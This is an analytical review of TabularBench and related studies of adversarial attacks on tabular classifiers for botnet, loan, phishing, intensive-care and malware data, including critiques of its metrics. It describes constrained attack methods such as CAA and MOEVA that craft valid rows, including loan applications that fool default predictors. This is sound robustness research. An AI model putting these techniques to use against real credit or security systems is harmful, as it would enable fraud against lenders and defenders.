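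The loan data took the most preparation. The raw Lending Club file has 151 columns and covers only loans that the company approved, so the task is to predict which approved borrowers will fail to repay. Simonetto and colleagues kept loans that had ended in full repayment or a write-off. They dropped columns with more than 30% of values missing and those containing information the lender could not have had at the time of the application. Many versions of this dataset keep that information, which makes the prediction trivial.

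The botnet data cover Neris, one of the three botnets in the FENCE experiments. The attacker can change 432 of the 756 columns. The rules include physical limits, such as a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes. The test set has about 55,000 rows, but only about 400 are botnet traffic, so each of those accounts for about a quarter of a percentage point in the scores.

The intensive-care data fit the benchmark least well. The model predicts whether a patient will die, and the attack makes it predict survival, but there is no obvious motive for doing this. The score is more useful as a measure of how badly small errors in a patient's record could mislead the model. The data also carry a restricted health-data licence, so they only loosely meet the condition that datasets be public.

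### Five networks and fourteen ways to train them

Simonetto and colleagues took five network designs from an earlier survey of deep learning for tables:

- **TabTransformer** uses attention, the mechanism behind language models, to turn each category into a list of numbers that also depends on the row's other categories.
- **TabNet** works in several steps. At each step, attention selects which columns to use, and the network combines the results at the end.
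- **RLN** (Regularization Learning Networks) learns a separate penalty for each weight. This drives many weights towards zero and leaves a sparse network.
- **STG** (Stochastic Gates) puts a random gate on each column and learns which gates to keep open, so the network relies on fewer columns.
- **VIME** first trains on rows with some values hidden, learning to detect and fill in the gaps, and then learns to classify.

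TabularBench tuned each network for the highest cross-validation AUC, then trained it in 14 ways, combining standard or adversarial training with each of seven data augmentation settings. One setting uses only real rows, and the other six add artificial ones. Five of these use generative models (WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE), and the sixth, Cutmix, mixes the columns of two real rows from the same class.

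Augmented training uses equal numbers of real and artificial rows in each batch. If the training is also adversarial, the attack alters half of the real rows and half of the artificial ones. The test rows are always real.

The full grid would contain 5 × 5 × 14 = 350 models, but the paper has results for 280. It has no results for GOGGLE on the botnet data, and the malware networks had no augmentation.

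Simonetto and colleagues do not state which attack generates the adversarial training rows, how many steps it takes or what ε it uses, so a reader could not repeat the training from the TabularBench paper alone. They used plain PGD in their paper on CAA, so PGD is the most likely choice, although one code example in the TabularBench paper mentions adversarial training with CAA. If the training ε was much smaller than the test ε, the results would understate how robust adversarial training could make the networks.

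### Attack and scoring, step by step

The evaluation of one trained network goes like this:

1. Take test rows from the critical class.
2. Classify them. The rows that the network gets wrong count as errors, and the attack skips them.
3. Run CAPGD, the gradient attack, on the other rows for 10 steps, with ε = 0.5 in L2 distance.
4. Run MOEVA, the evolutionary search, on the rows that survive. It runs for 100 generations, with 100 new candidates in each.
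5. Check every attacked row against the constraints. If a row breaks one, put the original row back. The network classified that row correctly, so the attack on it has failed.
6. Divide the number of rows that the network still classifies correctly by the number of rows in step 1. This is the robust accuracy.

When run for only 10 steps, CAPGD checks whether to halve its step size after step 3, after step 5 and then after every later step.

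TabularBench's "ID accuracy" is the share of rows that the network classifies correctly in step 2. Only critical-class rows enter the calculation, so this score is critical-class recall. False alarms affect neither this score nor the robust accuracy.

Simonetto and colleagues repeated the evaluation with five random seeds. The seeds seem to change only the attack, because accuracy before the attack has a standard deviation of zero for every network. Each result therefore comes from a single trained network. The results don't show how much a score would change if the network were retrained, so small differences between training methods may be due to chance.

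### What happens to invalid rows

Putting the original row back in step 5 is fair, since an attacker gains nothing from a row that the system would reject. But it also makes an attack that ignores the constraints look harmless. Simonetto and colleagues ran such an attack alongside CAA. The table shows the share of critical-class rows that four networks classified correctly after standard training.

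| Network and data | No attack | Attack that ignores constraints | CAA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabNet, botnet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| TabNet, loans | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| TabTransformer, phishing | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| TabNet, intensive care | 79.7% | 73.1% | 5.3% |

Testing these networks with an image-style attack and discarding the invalid rows would make TabNet look perfectly safe on botnet traffic. Counting those rows as successful attacks would instead make the model look weaker than it is. To avoid both errors, the attack itself has to search for valid rows.

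After standard training, the correlation between robustness to the unconstrained attack and robustness to the constrained one is only 0.15 on the loan data, but it is 0.62 on the intensive-care data. Simonetto and colleagues' claim that the two are unrelated is therefore too strong.

Two other evaluation projects handle invalid rows differently. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, ranked attacks, whereas TabularBench ranks models. They ran five image-style attacks, with random noise as a baseline, against four kinds of model on 11 datasets, including census incomes and wine quality. They measured how often each attack succeeded and how noticeable its changes were. "Noticeable" combined four measures:

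- the distance from the original row;
- the share of columns changed;
- how often the attacked row was a statistical outlier;
- the size of the changes relative to each column's usual spread.

DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point where the model's decision flips, had the best balance between fooling the models and keeping the changes subtle. PGD and two similar attacks fooled the models reliably, but they turned nearly every row of the census data into an outlier.

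This ranking has two weaknesses. He and colleagues combine the four measures with a harmonic mean so that a failure on any one measure would show. But the smallest value dominates a harmonic mean, and small values are good on their scale, so an attack can score well by doing very well on one measure and badly on the other three. They also describe no check of the relations between columns. On the datasets with categories, PGD changed about half of the one-hot columns, but the limit of 0.3 per column is too small to turn a 0 into a 1, so TabularBench would count many of PGD's successes as failures.

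AURORA, an open-source testing tool by Silva and colleagues, keeps implausible rows but gives them less weight. It compares each attack's distance from the original rows with a threshold, which is 2 for every categorical column plus the medians of the numerical columns. An attack within the threshold counts in full. At twice the threshold its weight is a tenth, and the weight keeps falling as the distance grows. A broken one-hot group adds to the distance only if the distance already exceeds the threshold, so an impossible category close to the original can still count in full.

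AURORA's final score, from 0 to 100, is 100 minus the average of three percentages: how often the attack produces the class the attacker wants, how often it changes the prediction at all, and how much of the model's accuracy it removes. Silva and colleagues applied AURORA to a CatBoost tree ensemble that detected network intrusions from four columns with 99.7% accuracy.

| Attacks used | Score, average over attacks | Score, strongest attacks only |
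| --- | --- | --- |
| Original versions, which ignore constraints | 83 | 73 |
| Versions that respect column types | 65 | 13 |

The model looked safer under the original attacks for the same reason TabNet did in TabularBench. One of those attacks, HopSkipJump, changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it did so by putting numbers as large as 247,739 in columns that should hold 0 or 1. The weighting reduced that 81.8% to 0.12%. The score of 13 comes from A2PM, an attack that keeps to the value ranges and category combinations found in real data. A2PM changed 89.2% of the predictions in under 0.2 seconds.

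The strongest-attack score is more reliable than the average, which depends on which attacks the tool includes. One of the four, ZOO, failed on every row, and without it the average would drop from 65 to about 54. AURORA has no rules that link one column to another, which Silva and colleagues leave for future work, so even the strongest-attack score of 13 comes from attacks that only had to satisfy each column's constraints separately.

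### Are the malware detectors really robust?

On four of the five datasets, CAA broke at least one network almost completely after standard training. On the malware data it broke none.

| Data | Correct before the attack, five networks | Correct after CAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Botnet | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% |
| Loans | 66.4–69.5% | 0.0–53.6% |
| Phishing | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% |
| Intensive care | 72.3–79.8% | 5.3–63.8% |
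| Malware | 93–99% | 93–97% |

The malware scores stayed at 92–99% with adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues call these networks "completely robust" with or without it, so they excluded malware from the augmentation experiments. But the attack may have been too weak for a table with 24,222 columns.

The budget is the first reason to think so. If the attacker spreads ε = 0.5 evenly over all the columns, each one moves by about 0.003. Concentrating the budget does not help much either, because many of the columns record which system functions a file imports. If these are yes-or-no columns on a 0-to-1 scale, adding a single import moves the input a distance of 1, twice the budget. The attacker can then use only columns that can change by small amounts, such as the proportion of each byte value, whereas a real malware author can add imports freely.

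The search was also short. MOEVA tries 100 × 100 = 10,000 candidates per file, fewer than half the number of columns. On the botnet data, which have only 756 columns, the same group had already seen a network's score fall from 94% to zero with ten times as many generations. Valid rows are also harder to find in the malware data, because most columns take part in each of the seven constraints. Simonetto and colleagues describe the dataset as challenging to attack, so a high score there is weak evidence that the model is robust.

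Fixed settings can also make other attacks look weak. In TabAttackBench, He and colleagues found that one iterative attack's success rate against a transformer fell from 100% to about 40% on one dataset as they raised the attack's budget, although a larger budget should never help the defender. The attack had been overshooting, and its success rate stayed high when they used smaller steps and 20 iterations instead of 10.

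The malware sample may also have been small. All 20 malware scores in the paper are whole percentages, while the scores for the other datasets have decimals, so Simonetto and colleagues either rounded the malware scores more heavily or attacked only 100 files.

However, the networks probably do resist very small changes to a file's row. All five separate malware from harmless files very well, with an AUC of about 0.99, so many files may lie far from the decision boundary. The number of columns also can't be the whole explanation, because gradient attacks easily fool ordinary image classifiers with thousands of inputs.

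That is much less than resisting a malware author. AIMED got about 24% of the detected malware past the random forest that Dyrmishi and colleagues trained on the same collection of files. Testing the five networks against AIMED would be more informative than raising ε, because AIMED changes files and has no distance limit.

### The leaderboard and its model, RobustBench

Simonetto and colleagues published their results on a public leaderboard and made the datasets, code and trained networks available for download. They invited other researchers to submit models and defences, said they would welcome new datasets, and promised regular updates. The paper shows part of the botnet leaderboard as it stood on 12 June 2024. It ranks models by robust accuracy and also lists AUC, precision and MCC. All the entries shown come from the group's own experiments.

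There is little evidence that other groups have adopted TabularBench. The Luxembourg Institute of Health's research portal lists four citations for the paper by Simonetto and colleagues, but the count is undated. A 2025 paper by He and colleagues omits TabularBench from its table of existing benchmarks. Silva and colleagues mention it but group it with general attack toolkits. Outside the benchmark, Simonetto applied the methods to a case from the bank BGL BNP Paribas in a doctoral thesis.

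The leaderboard is modelled on RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues started in 2020 for image classifiers. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of three gradient attacks and one random search, and CAA likewise combines gradients and search. Simonetto and colleagues also based their defences on methods that had done well on RobustBench. RobustBench needs no feature constraints because it tests only image classifiers.

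RobustBench collects models from many research groups, each trying to get the best result, whereas one group trained all the models in TabularBench with the same code. This makes training methods easier to compare in TabularBench, but a method's score depends on how well that group tuned it.

RobustBench also records a lower score when someone breaks a model with a stronger attack than AutoAttack, while TabularBench's main scores stay at the standard budget. Simonetto and colleagues reran the attack on their best defended models with ε up to 5, up to 100 gradient steps and up to 1,000 search generations. But the main results still list RLN at 94% on botnet traffic after standard training, even though the group's earlier work had reduced that figure to zero.

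TabularBench attacks only the critical class, so a model that put every row in that class would score 100%. RobustBench attacks images from every class, and a model that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would score 10% because the ten classes are equally common.

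## Botnet detection and intensive care: high robust scores from classifiers that flag nearly everything

TabularBench attacks only the critical class, so networks that flag almost every row get the highest robust scores on the botnet and intensive-care data. The benchmark's appendix shows this, and it also shows that some of the gains from adversarial training are real.

### Rebuilding one leaderboard row

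The top entry in the TabularBench paper's screenshot of the botnet leaderboard is an STG network that Simonetto and colleagues trained adversarially on real rows and artificial rows from TVAE, a generative model. Its robust accuracy is 0.983, but its precision is 0.0127, its accuracy is 0.436 and its MCC is 0.07.

The scores in the screenshot have enough decimals to recover the underlying counts. The recall of 0.982801 is 400/407, so the test set has 407 botnet rows. The precision of 0.0127069 means the network flagged 31,479 rows to catch those 400. The accuracy then gives a test set of 55,082 rows. The same arithmetic works for the STG network with standard training and no artificial rows.

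| | STG, standard training | STG, adversarial training with TVAE rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Botnet rows flagged | 388 | 400 |
| Botnet rows missed | 19 | 7 |
| Normal rows flagged | 7 | 31,079 |
| Normal rows passed | 54,668 | 23,596 |
| Robust accuracy | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| MCC | 0.967 | 0.072 |

The leaderboard ranks the second network first. It catches 12 more botnet rows but raises about 31,000 more false alarms, or roughly 2,600 for each extra detection, which is too many for any security team to use it. The next two entries have the same problem to a lesser degree, with about 6,000 and 3,900 false alarms.

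The network's AUC is still 0.981, so it ranks botnet traffic above normal traffic almost as well as the plain version does, but its threshold is too low. A higher threshold would remove most of the false alarms, but the network's robust accuracy there is unknown, because the attack only had to cross the existing threshold.

The screenshot covers only STG. Of the 60 botnet networks in the appendix, the eight with the highest robust accuracy, six of them at exactly 100%, all have an MCC of about 0.1 or less. The ninth, an RLN network trained adversarially with rows from the generator TableGAN, reaches a robust accuracy of 97.5% without flagging nearly everything. It catches 397 botnet rows with about 46 false alarms.

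### Flagging everything and flagging nothing

A *near-constant classifier* gives almost every row the same answer. Simonetto and colleagues list clean scores for 270 networks on the botnet, loan, phishing and intensive-care data, and 30 have an MCC of 0.000. Of those, 17 flag every row and 13 flag none. TabNet accounts for 24 of the 30.

Networks that flag everything and networks that flag nothing are both useless, but almost all of the first kind score 100% on robust accuracy, while the second kind score 0%. On botnet traffic, TabNet flagged two of the 55,082 rows after adversarial training on real rows alone, one of them correctly, and its robust accuracy was 0.2%. After adversarial training with TVAE rows, it flagged everything and scored 100%.

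The intensive-care data (WiDS) have the most cases. Ten of the 70 networks score 100% there (seven TabNet, two VIME and one RLN), and all ten have an MCC of 0 because they predict that every patient will die. About 9% of the test patients die, so these networks are about 9% accurate and could not help a hospital decide whom to treat first. An eleventh network with an MCC of 0 scores 99.2%. The best score from a network that still separates patients who die from those who survive is 73.8%.

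TabNet, trained adversarially with rows from Cutmix, also predicts death for every patient before the attack, but its robust accuracy is only 37.4%. Its scores for many patients must lie so close above the threshold that a small change pushes them under. So giving every test row the same answer usually brings a perfect robust score but doesn't guarantee one.

### Which gains are real

The comparison is cleaner without artificial rows. On botnet traffic, false alarms can again be worked out from precision and recall.

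| Network, botnet data | Robust accuracy, standard training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | False alarms, standard | False alarms, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VIME | 40.8% | 94.0% | 1 | 1 |
| RLN | 94.0% | 97.1% | 88 | 42 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 7 | 7 |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.1% | 7 | 3 |
| TabNet | 0.0% | 0.2% | 17 | 1 |

VIME has the most convincing result in the benchmark. Before the attack, it flags 387 botnet rows and one normal row with either standard or adversarial training. After the attack, it still flags about 166 botnet rows with standard training and about 383 with adversarial training. AUC falls from 0.987 to 0.983.

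RLN's robust accuracy is three points higher than that of the network with standard training, and it raises half as many false alarms. The accuracy gain may be an underestimate, because the network with standard training loses its robustness under a longer attack search.

TabTransformer and STG had almost nothing to gain from adversarial training. After standard training, each catches 388 botnet rows with 7 false alarms, as do ten other networks in the appendix. These identical results suggest that the networks learned the same simple rule, and the attack may be unable to change the columns that rule uses.

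Before adversarial training, TabNet was accurate on ordinary traffic but had no robustness to attacks. Adversarial training made it miss 406 of 407 botnet rows, even with no attacker present.

The intensive-care results need more careful interpretation because none of the networks is very accurate to begin with. The false-alarm rate below is the share of surviving patients for whom the network predicts death, calculated from accuracy and recall. Each cell gives the value after standard training, then after adversarial training.

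| Network, intensive-care data | Robust accuracy | False-alarm rate | AUC | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabTransformer | 45.9% → 65.1% | 18% → 20% | 0.874 → 0.869 | 0.383 → 0.373 |
| RLN | 60.9% → 66.6% | 20% → 21% | 0.869 → 0.867 | 0.376 → 0.370 |
| VIME | 50.3% → 52.1% | 17% → 17% | 0.865 → 0.858 | 0.384 → 0.376 |
| STG | 63.8% → 45.2% | 22% → 10% | 0.866 → 0.865 | 0.361 → 0.424 |
| TabNet | 5.3% → 58.4% | 22% → 98% | 0.870 → 0.835 | 0.365 → 0.003 |

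TabTransformer and RLN gained robustness with little downside. Before adversarial training, the attack flipped TabTransformer's prediction for 39% of the patients it had correctly flagged. Afterward, the attack flipped 16%. The false-alarm rate rose by about two points, which can explain only a small part of this drop. VIME's gain of 1.8 points is too small to rely on because each result comes from a single trained network.

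TabNet has by far the largest gain in robust accuracy, but the gain is misleading because the network now predicts that 98% of the survivors will die. Its MCC is 0.003, just above 0, the value at which it would count as collapsed.

STG did the reverse. Adversarial training made it flag fewer patients, so it missed more of those who died, and its robust accuracy fell by almost 19 points. But it also halved its false alarms, and its MCC rose. The AUC barely moved, so most of the change could be a shift in the threshold. It is hard to tell from these numbers whether STG became less robust or just flagged patients less readily. The share of flagged patients whom the attack flipped rose from 18% to 28%, but a higher threshold could also cause that by leaving more of the flagged patients close to it.

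The paper's summary table shows only five points of this drop because it gives STG's robust accuracy after standard training as 50.3%, while the detailed table gives 63.8%. The 50.3% is VIME's score, probably copied into the wrong column. Even a five-point drop would contradict the claim, printed directly under the summary table, that adversarial training improves robust accuracy "for all the cases".

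### Why clean and robust scores rise together

Simonetto and colleagues report that after adversarial training, networks with a high clean score also tend to have a high robust score. The Pearson correlation r between the two scores is 0.03 to 0.22 after standard training and 0.70 to 1.00 after adversarial training, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Someone choosing a network might conclude that after adversarial training, ordinary test performance is a good guide to robustness.

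However, the "clean score" here is critical-class recall, and robust accuracy counts the same rows after the attack. If s is the share of correctly flagged rows that the attack flips, then

robust accuracy = recall × (1 − s)

After standard training, s ranges from almost 0 to 1 depending on the network, so recall is a poor predictor of robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes s small for most networks, so their robust accuracy is not much lower than their recall. The two then rise and fall together, and a network can increase both by flagging more rows.

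Near-constant classifiers strengthen the effect on some datasets because they add points at the extreme ends of the line. The published p-values are consistent with a calculation that excludes networks with an MCC of exactly 0 but keeps those just above 0. The last column of the table shows r recalculated from the appendix without networks with an MCC below 0.15.

| Data | r, standard training | r, adversarial training | r, adversarial training, MCC of at least 0.15 |
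| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botnet | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Loans | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Phishing | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Intensive care | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The perfect correlation on botnet data depends on two TabNets that catch almost no botnet traffic before or after the attack. Without the six networks that fail the MCC test, the correlation is 0.53, which means very little because recall varies only between 94.6% and 97.5%, a difference of about 12 rows. On phishing data, a single TabNet with a recall of 0.8% raises the correlation from 0.47 to 0.70.

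In the intensive-care data, by contrast, excluding near-constant classifiers removes only the TabNet with the 98% false-alarm rate, and r rises to 0.95. Such classifiers therefore can't fully explain the correlation. It is strong because recall varies widely, from 53% to 85%, while the attack flips a fairly similar share of rows in most networks.

Among the 26 remaining intensive-care networks, robust accuracy has a correlation of about −0.74 with MCC, which measures classification across all patients. The networks with the highest robust scores tend to flag the most patients, and because the data contain so few deaths, the extra false alarms lower MCC. Choosing a network by robust accuracy would usually mean choosing one that is worse at ordinary classification.

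### What the benchmark's designers did about it

Simonetto and colleagues left the collapsed networks out of the main figures, but they disclosed this and published the full scores in the appendix. The leaderboard also lists the MCC for the top STG entry, which makes the problem visible.

There is also a reasonable argument for attacking only one class. Botnet operators, phishers and malware authors want malicious inputs to pass as normal and gain nothing from the opposite mistake. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy is the only relevant metric when only one class is attacked. This fits the attacker's goals, but the defender must also deal with false alarms, which occur on ordinary rows without any attack.

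The paper's filter for collapsed networks is also too narrow. It looks for an MCC of exactly 0, which catches a network that flags every row but misses the STG network with 31,079 false alarms and the TabNet that predicts death for 98% of survivors. The paper's main summary table reports that TabNet's score as rising from 5.3% to 58.4%.

They also looked for the cause of the collapse. On the loan data, they compared artificial rows from WGAN, a generator they considered problematic, with rows from TableGAN and CTGAN, which they considered healthy. They plotted the distributions of the label and five columns, ran three statistical tests, and trained a detector to tell WGAN's rows from TableGAN's. The detector did no better than chance. They concluded that no evident property of the artificial rows explains the collapse.

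The conclusion is plausible, but the cause is more likely to be TabNet's own training, or the way the benchmark tuned it, than any particular generator. Among the loan networks, only TabNet ever has an MCC of 0, and it does so after adversarial training with no artificial rows. Generators may still matter for the milder cases, since several botnet networks flagged far more traffic after training on rows from CTGAN or TVAE.

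### Fairer ways to report robustness

The simplest fix is to print MCC next to every robust score and rank only networks whose MCC is above some minimum. This would have removed the first eight botnet networks and the first eleven intensive-care networks from the rankings. AUC can't replace MCC here because it ignores the classification threshold. VIME with CTGAN rows flags every botnet test row and still has an AUC of 0.972.

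AUC is useful for telling whether a collapsed network can be repaired. The botnet TabNet that flagged two rows has an AUC of 0.978, so a lower threshold might repair it. One intensive-care RLN that flags every patient has an AUC of 0.425, worse than chance, and no threshold would help.

MCC has a weakness of its own. It depends on the threshold and on how rare the critical class is, so a cautious network can gain MCC while it misses more of the cases that matter, as STG did on the intensive-care data. A fixed false-alarm rate deals with this more directly:

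1. Decide how many false alarms are acceptable, for example one in every 1,000 normal rows.
2. Using validation data, set each network's threshold to meet that limit.
3. Attack the critical-class rows against the new threshold and report the share that the network still flags.

A limit of one in 1,000 allows about 55 false alarms on the botnet test set. The adversarially trained RLN already meets it, with 42. The STG network with TVAE rows would have to raise its threshold a long way, and its robust score would then reflect a setting someone might use. A network that gives every row the same score would have to flag none, and its robust score would be 0%. However, the right limit differs between applications, so the benchmark would need one for each dataset. It would also have to rerun the attacks, because CAA's results at the old threshold are a poor guide to its results at the new one.

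Evaluators could also attack both classes and average the two robust scores, so that any constant classifier would get 50%. This makes most sense for the intensive-care data, where a record error that makes a healthy patient look close to death also matters. The case is weaker for botnet detection, though an attacker might want to overwhelm security staff with false alarms.

Averaging scores over the classes matters as much as attacking both classes. The AURORA tool from Silva and colleagues attacks every row and reports clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and a confusion matrix. But the confusion matrix compares predictions before and after the attack, so a botnet detector that never flags anything would look perfectly stable, with 99.3% accuracy both times. Plain accuracy is a poor robustness metric for data this unbalanced, though Silva and colleagues note that no universal one exists.

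The Luxembourg group has since partly addressed this problem. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tests pre-trained networks that classify a new row by reading a set of labelled example rows. The experimenters drew these example sets with ten random seeds, with and without balancing the classes. They compared the sets by MCC on validation data before the attack, which makes a near-constant classifier an unlikely choice. The main score is still robust accuracy on the positive class alone, so it doesn't count false alarms.

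## Loan applications: what constrained adversarial training gains and costs

A lender that refuses too many good borrowers loses business, so in loan scoring these false alarms, which TabularBench leaves out of its robust score, matter as much as the attacks. In an early study, *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues attacked a major bank's live credit-scoring system. Image-style attacks failed to produce feasible applications, so the researchers used a black-box genetic algorithm. Because bank staff can check applications by hand, the changes also had to be small enough to pass unnoticed. The search objective was specific to that bank and needed expert knowledge and tuning, which limited its use elsewhere.

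### The first constrained defences

MOEVA, the evolutionary attack, removed those limits. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* tested it on Lending Club loans in 2021, along with two defences. The target was a small neural network with three hidden layers and an AUC of 0.72. The attacks started from 4,000 loans that the network had flagged as likely defaults, and could change each one by an L2 distance of up to 0.2.

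| Attack | Found a row that obeys the rules | Found a row that fools the network | Found a row that does both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 0% | 22.2% | 0% |
| PGD, then a solver to fix the row | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CPGD | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| MOEVA | 100% | 99.9% | 97.5% |

The solver results show why repairing PGD's output at the end doesn't work. The solver looked for a valid row near the one PGD had found. It usually found none within the budget, and the few it did find no longer fooled the network.

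The first defence was adversarial retraining on valid attacked rows, generated with a budget of 0.05, a quarter of the attacker's. The second added *engineered constraints*. Each constraint adds a column computed from two columns that the attacker can change, such as income and card balance. The new column is 1 if exactly one of the two values is at or above its column's average, and 0 otherwise. If the averages are $74,000 and $16,000, a borrower with an income of $60,000 and a balance of $20,000 gets a 1. If the attack raises the income to $75,000, both values are above average, so the new column must change to 0 or the row is invalid. The formula for the number of pairs suggests ten such columns, built from the five most important columns the attacker can change.

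| Defence | CPGD succeeds | MOEVA succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.9% | 97.5% |
| Retraining on CPGD rows | 8.8% | 94.9% |
| Retraining on the same number of MOEVA rows | 2.7% | 85.2% |
| Retraining on about three times as many MOEVA rows | – | 82.0% |
| Engineered constraints | 0% | 80.4% |
| Engineered constraints and the larger retraining | – | 77.4% |

On loans, MOEVA still succeeded against the best combination of defences more than 75% of the time, whereas either defence cut its success on botnet traffic from 100% to below 1%. The 2021 paper calls both defences effective, which overstates their effect on the loan network. A random forest trained on the same loans gained much more from retraining.

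The engineered constraints may also help less than the table suggests. In a real system, the lender's software would compute the new columns from the application, so they would always be correct without any effort from the applicant. An attack that edits rows directly, however, has to find matching values for these columns. MOEVA needed about 100 generations to reach an 84% success rate against the defended networks, compared with 12 against the undefended one, so part of the gain comes from slowing the search. An attack that recomputed the new columns after every change would show how much protection remains.

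### Testing with rows that could not exist

The rules in the loan data are hard to satisfy by accident because several are equations. The monthly installment I, for example, follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has an installment of $332.14. If an attack changes only the amount, lowering it to $9,900, the row is invalid because the installment should be $328.82.

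This is why an attack that ignores the rules makes every loan model look safe. In TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues found that TabTransformer, after standard training, recognised 69.5% of defaults both without an attack and under the unconstrained attack, but only 7.9% under CAA. For all five networks, with or without adversarial training, the unconstrained attack lowered the share of defaults recognised by less than 0.1 percentage points.

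| Network | Standard: no attack | Standard: under CAA | Adversarial: no attack | Adversarial: under CAA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Among the five standard networks, TabTransformer ranks first and STG last under the unconstrained attack, but STG is the only one that still catches more than a tenth of the defaults under CAA. The adversarially trained VIME scores 65.5% under the unconstrained attack but 10.4% under a valid one.

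Even CAA's scores are only upper bounds on robustness. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the attack budget on the standard STG network from 0.5 to 1, the share of defaults caught fell from 53.6% to 38.5%, but at a budget of 5 it rose to 48.9%. A larger budget can't make a network more robust, so the attack must have searched the larger space less well. But running the search for longer made little difference to any of the loan networks, though it did affect some of the botnet detectors.

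### What adversarial training did to the five networks

The 2024 papers don't give the training budget, but an earlier version of the work, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), used 4/255, a standard choice for images. Its networks were trained on perturbed rows that did not have to satisfy the data's constraints. The later networks were probably trained the same way, since the two sets of results for adversarially trained phishing and botnet detectors are nearly identical.

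The training budget of 4/255 is about 0.016. If it applies to each column separately, as is common for images, a row with 47 columns can move an L2 distance of at most 0.11, about a fifth of the test budget. If it applies to the whole row, it is about a thirtieth of the test budget. Either way, these networks faced much larger changes in testing than in training.

Adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN much more robust to the CAA attack. CAA flipped 89% of the defaults that the standard TabTransformer had caught, but only 5% of those caught by the adversarially trained version. For RLN the figure fell from 100% to 9%. Flagging more loans can't explain gains of this size, since the share of defaults caught without an attack rose by only 4.4 points for TabTransformer and 1.2 for RLN. The 2023 experiments, which used separately trained loan networks, had similar results, with TabTransformer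 at 70.8% under attack and RLN at 66.1%.

VIME gained little in both rounds, reaching 14.7% in 2023 and 10.4% in 2024, so a single bad training run is probably not the cause. Simonetto and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2023 that unconstrained examples are sufficient for tabular data. VIME is a clear exception, and they did not train on constrained examples for comparison.

The closest comparison is the 2021 work, which trained on valid rows and got much weaker results. MOEVA still succeeded against the retrained network 85% of the time, even with a smaller test budget (0.2 instead of 0.5). Generating new attacks at every training step probably matters more than making the training rows valid, but the two experiments used different networks. The obvious next experiment would be to train a VIME network on valid rows generated afresh at each step.

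Adversarial training made STG and TabNet worse. It lowered STG's score under attack from 53.6% to 12.1%, because the network stopped flagging most defaults even without an attack, and it led TabNet to approve every loan.

The sources do not explain this failure, but the training objective may be a cause. If a network cannot separate the classes once the attack has moved the rows, it can limit its loss by giving every loan almost the same score. A small shift in those scores then determines whether it approves everyone or refuses everyone. TabNet did both on the loan data, approving every applicant in one version and refusing every applicant in another that was trained with synthetic rows.

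### The cost per 1,000 applications

From TabularBench's whole-test scores, we can count the good borrowers a network turns away. The table covers 1,000 hypothetical applications, 200 of which will end in default. Lending Club had approved all the loans in the data, so "refused" here means that the network flagged them. Each cell gives the number after standard training, then after adversarial training, both without an attacker.

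| Network | Defaults refused | Good borrowers refused | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabTransformer | 140 → 148 | 307 → 358 | 0.717 → 0.711 |
| RLN | 137 → 139 | 296 → 311 | 0.719 → 0.716 |
| VIME | 134 → 131 | 289 → 280 | 0.714 → 0.713 |
| STG | 132 → 34 | 286 → 46 | 0.709 → 0.679 |
| TabNet | 134 → 0 | 278 → 0 | 0.722 → 0.656 |

With standard training, TabTransformer has a recall of 0.699, so it catches 0.699 × 200 ≈ 140 of the 200 defaults. Its accuracy is 0.633, so it classifies 633 of the 1,000 loans correctly. It therefore accepts 633 − 140 = 493 good borrowers and refuses the other 307. After adversarial training, recall is 0.738 and accuracy is 0.590, so it catches 148 defaults and refuses 358 good borrowers.

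The lender avoids about 8 more defaults and turns away about 51 more good customers. Without attacks, this is profitable only if a default costs more than about 6.5 times what a good loan earns.

If all 200 defaulters used CAA, the standard network would catch about 16 of them and the adversarially trained one about 141. If a default costs five times what a good loan earns, adversarial training pays for itself once about 4 of the 200 defaulters attack. If a default costs twice what a good loan earns, the number is about 30. These figures apply to attackers who know the network and all the rules, which few borrowers do, and they leave out good borrowers who might manipulate their own applications to avoid a refusal.

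Robustness itself also does not explain most of the 51 extra refusals. A lender can always catch more defaults by lowering the threshold for refusal. If the scores of defaulters and repayers both follow bell curves, a rough assumption that fits the published numbers well, the standard TabTransformer could catch 148 defaults by refusing about 345 good borrowers. The adversarially trained network refuses 358 to catch the same number. By this estimate, about 13 of the extra refusals come from a poorer ranking of applicants and the other 38 from a stricter threshold.

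RLN is the better choice if the lender cares most about ordinary customers. It rejects only 15 more good borrowers than it did before adversarial training, but it catches fewer defaults under attack than TabTransformer (63% compared with 70%).

### Why STG's accuracy went up

STG's accuracy rose from 0.646 to 0.788 after adversarial training, while its recall fell from 0.660 to 0.172. (The 15.6% in the earlier table is the same quantity, presumably measured on the sample of defaults that the attack used.)

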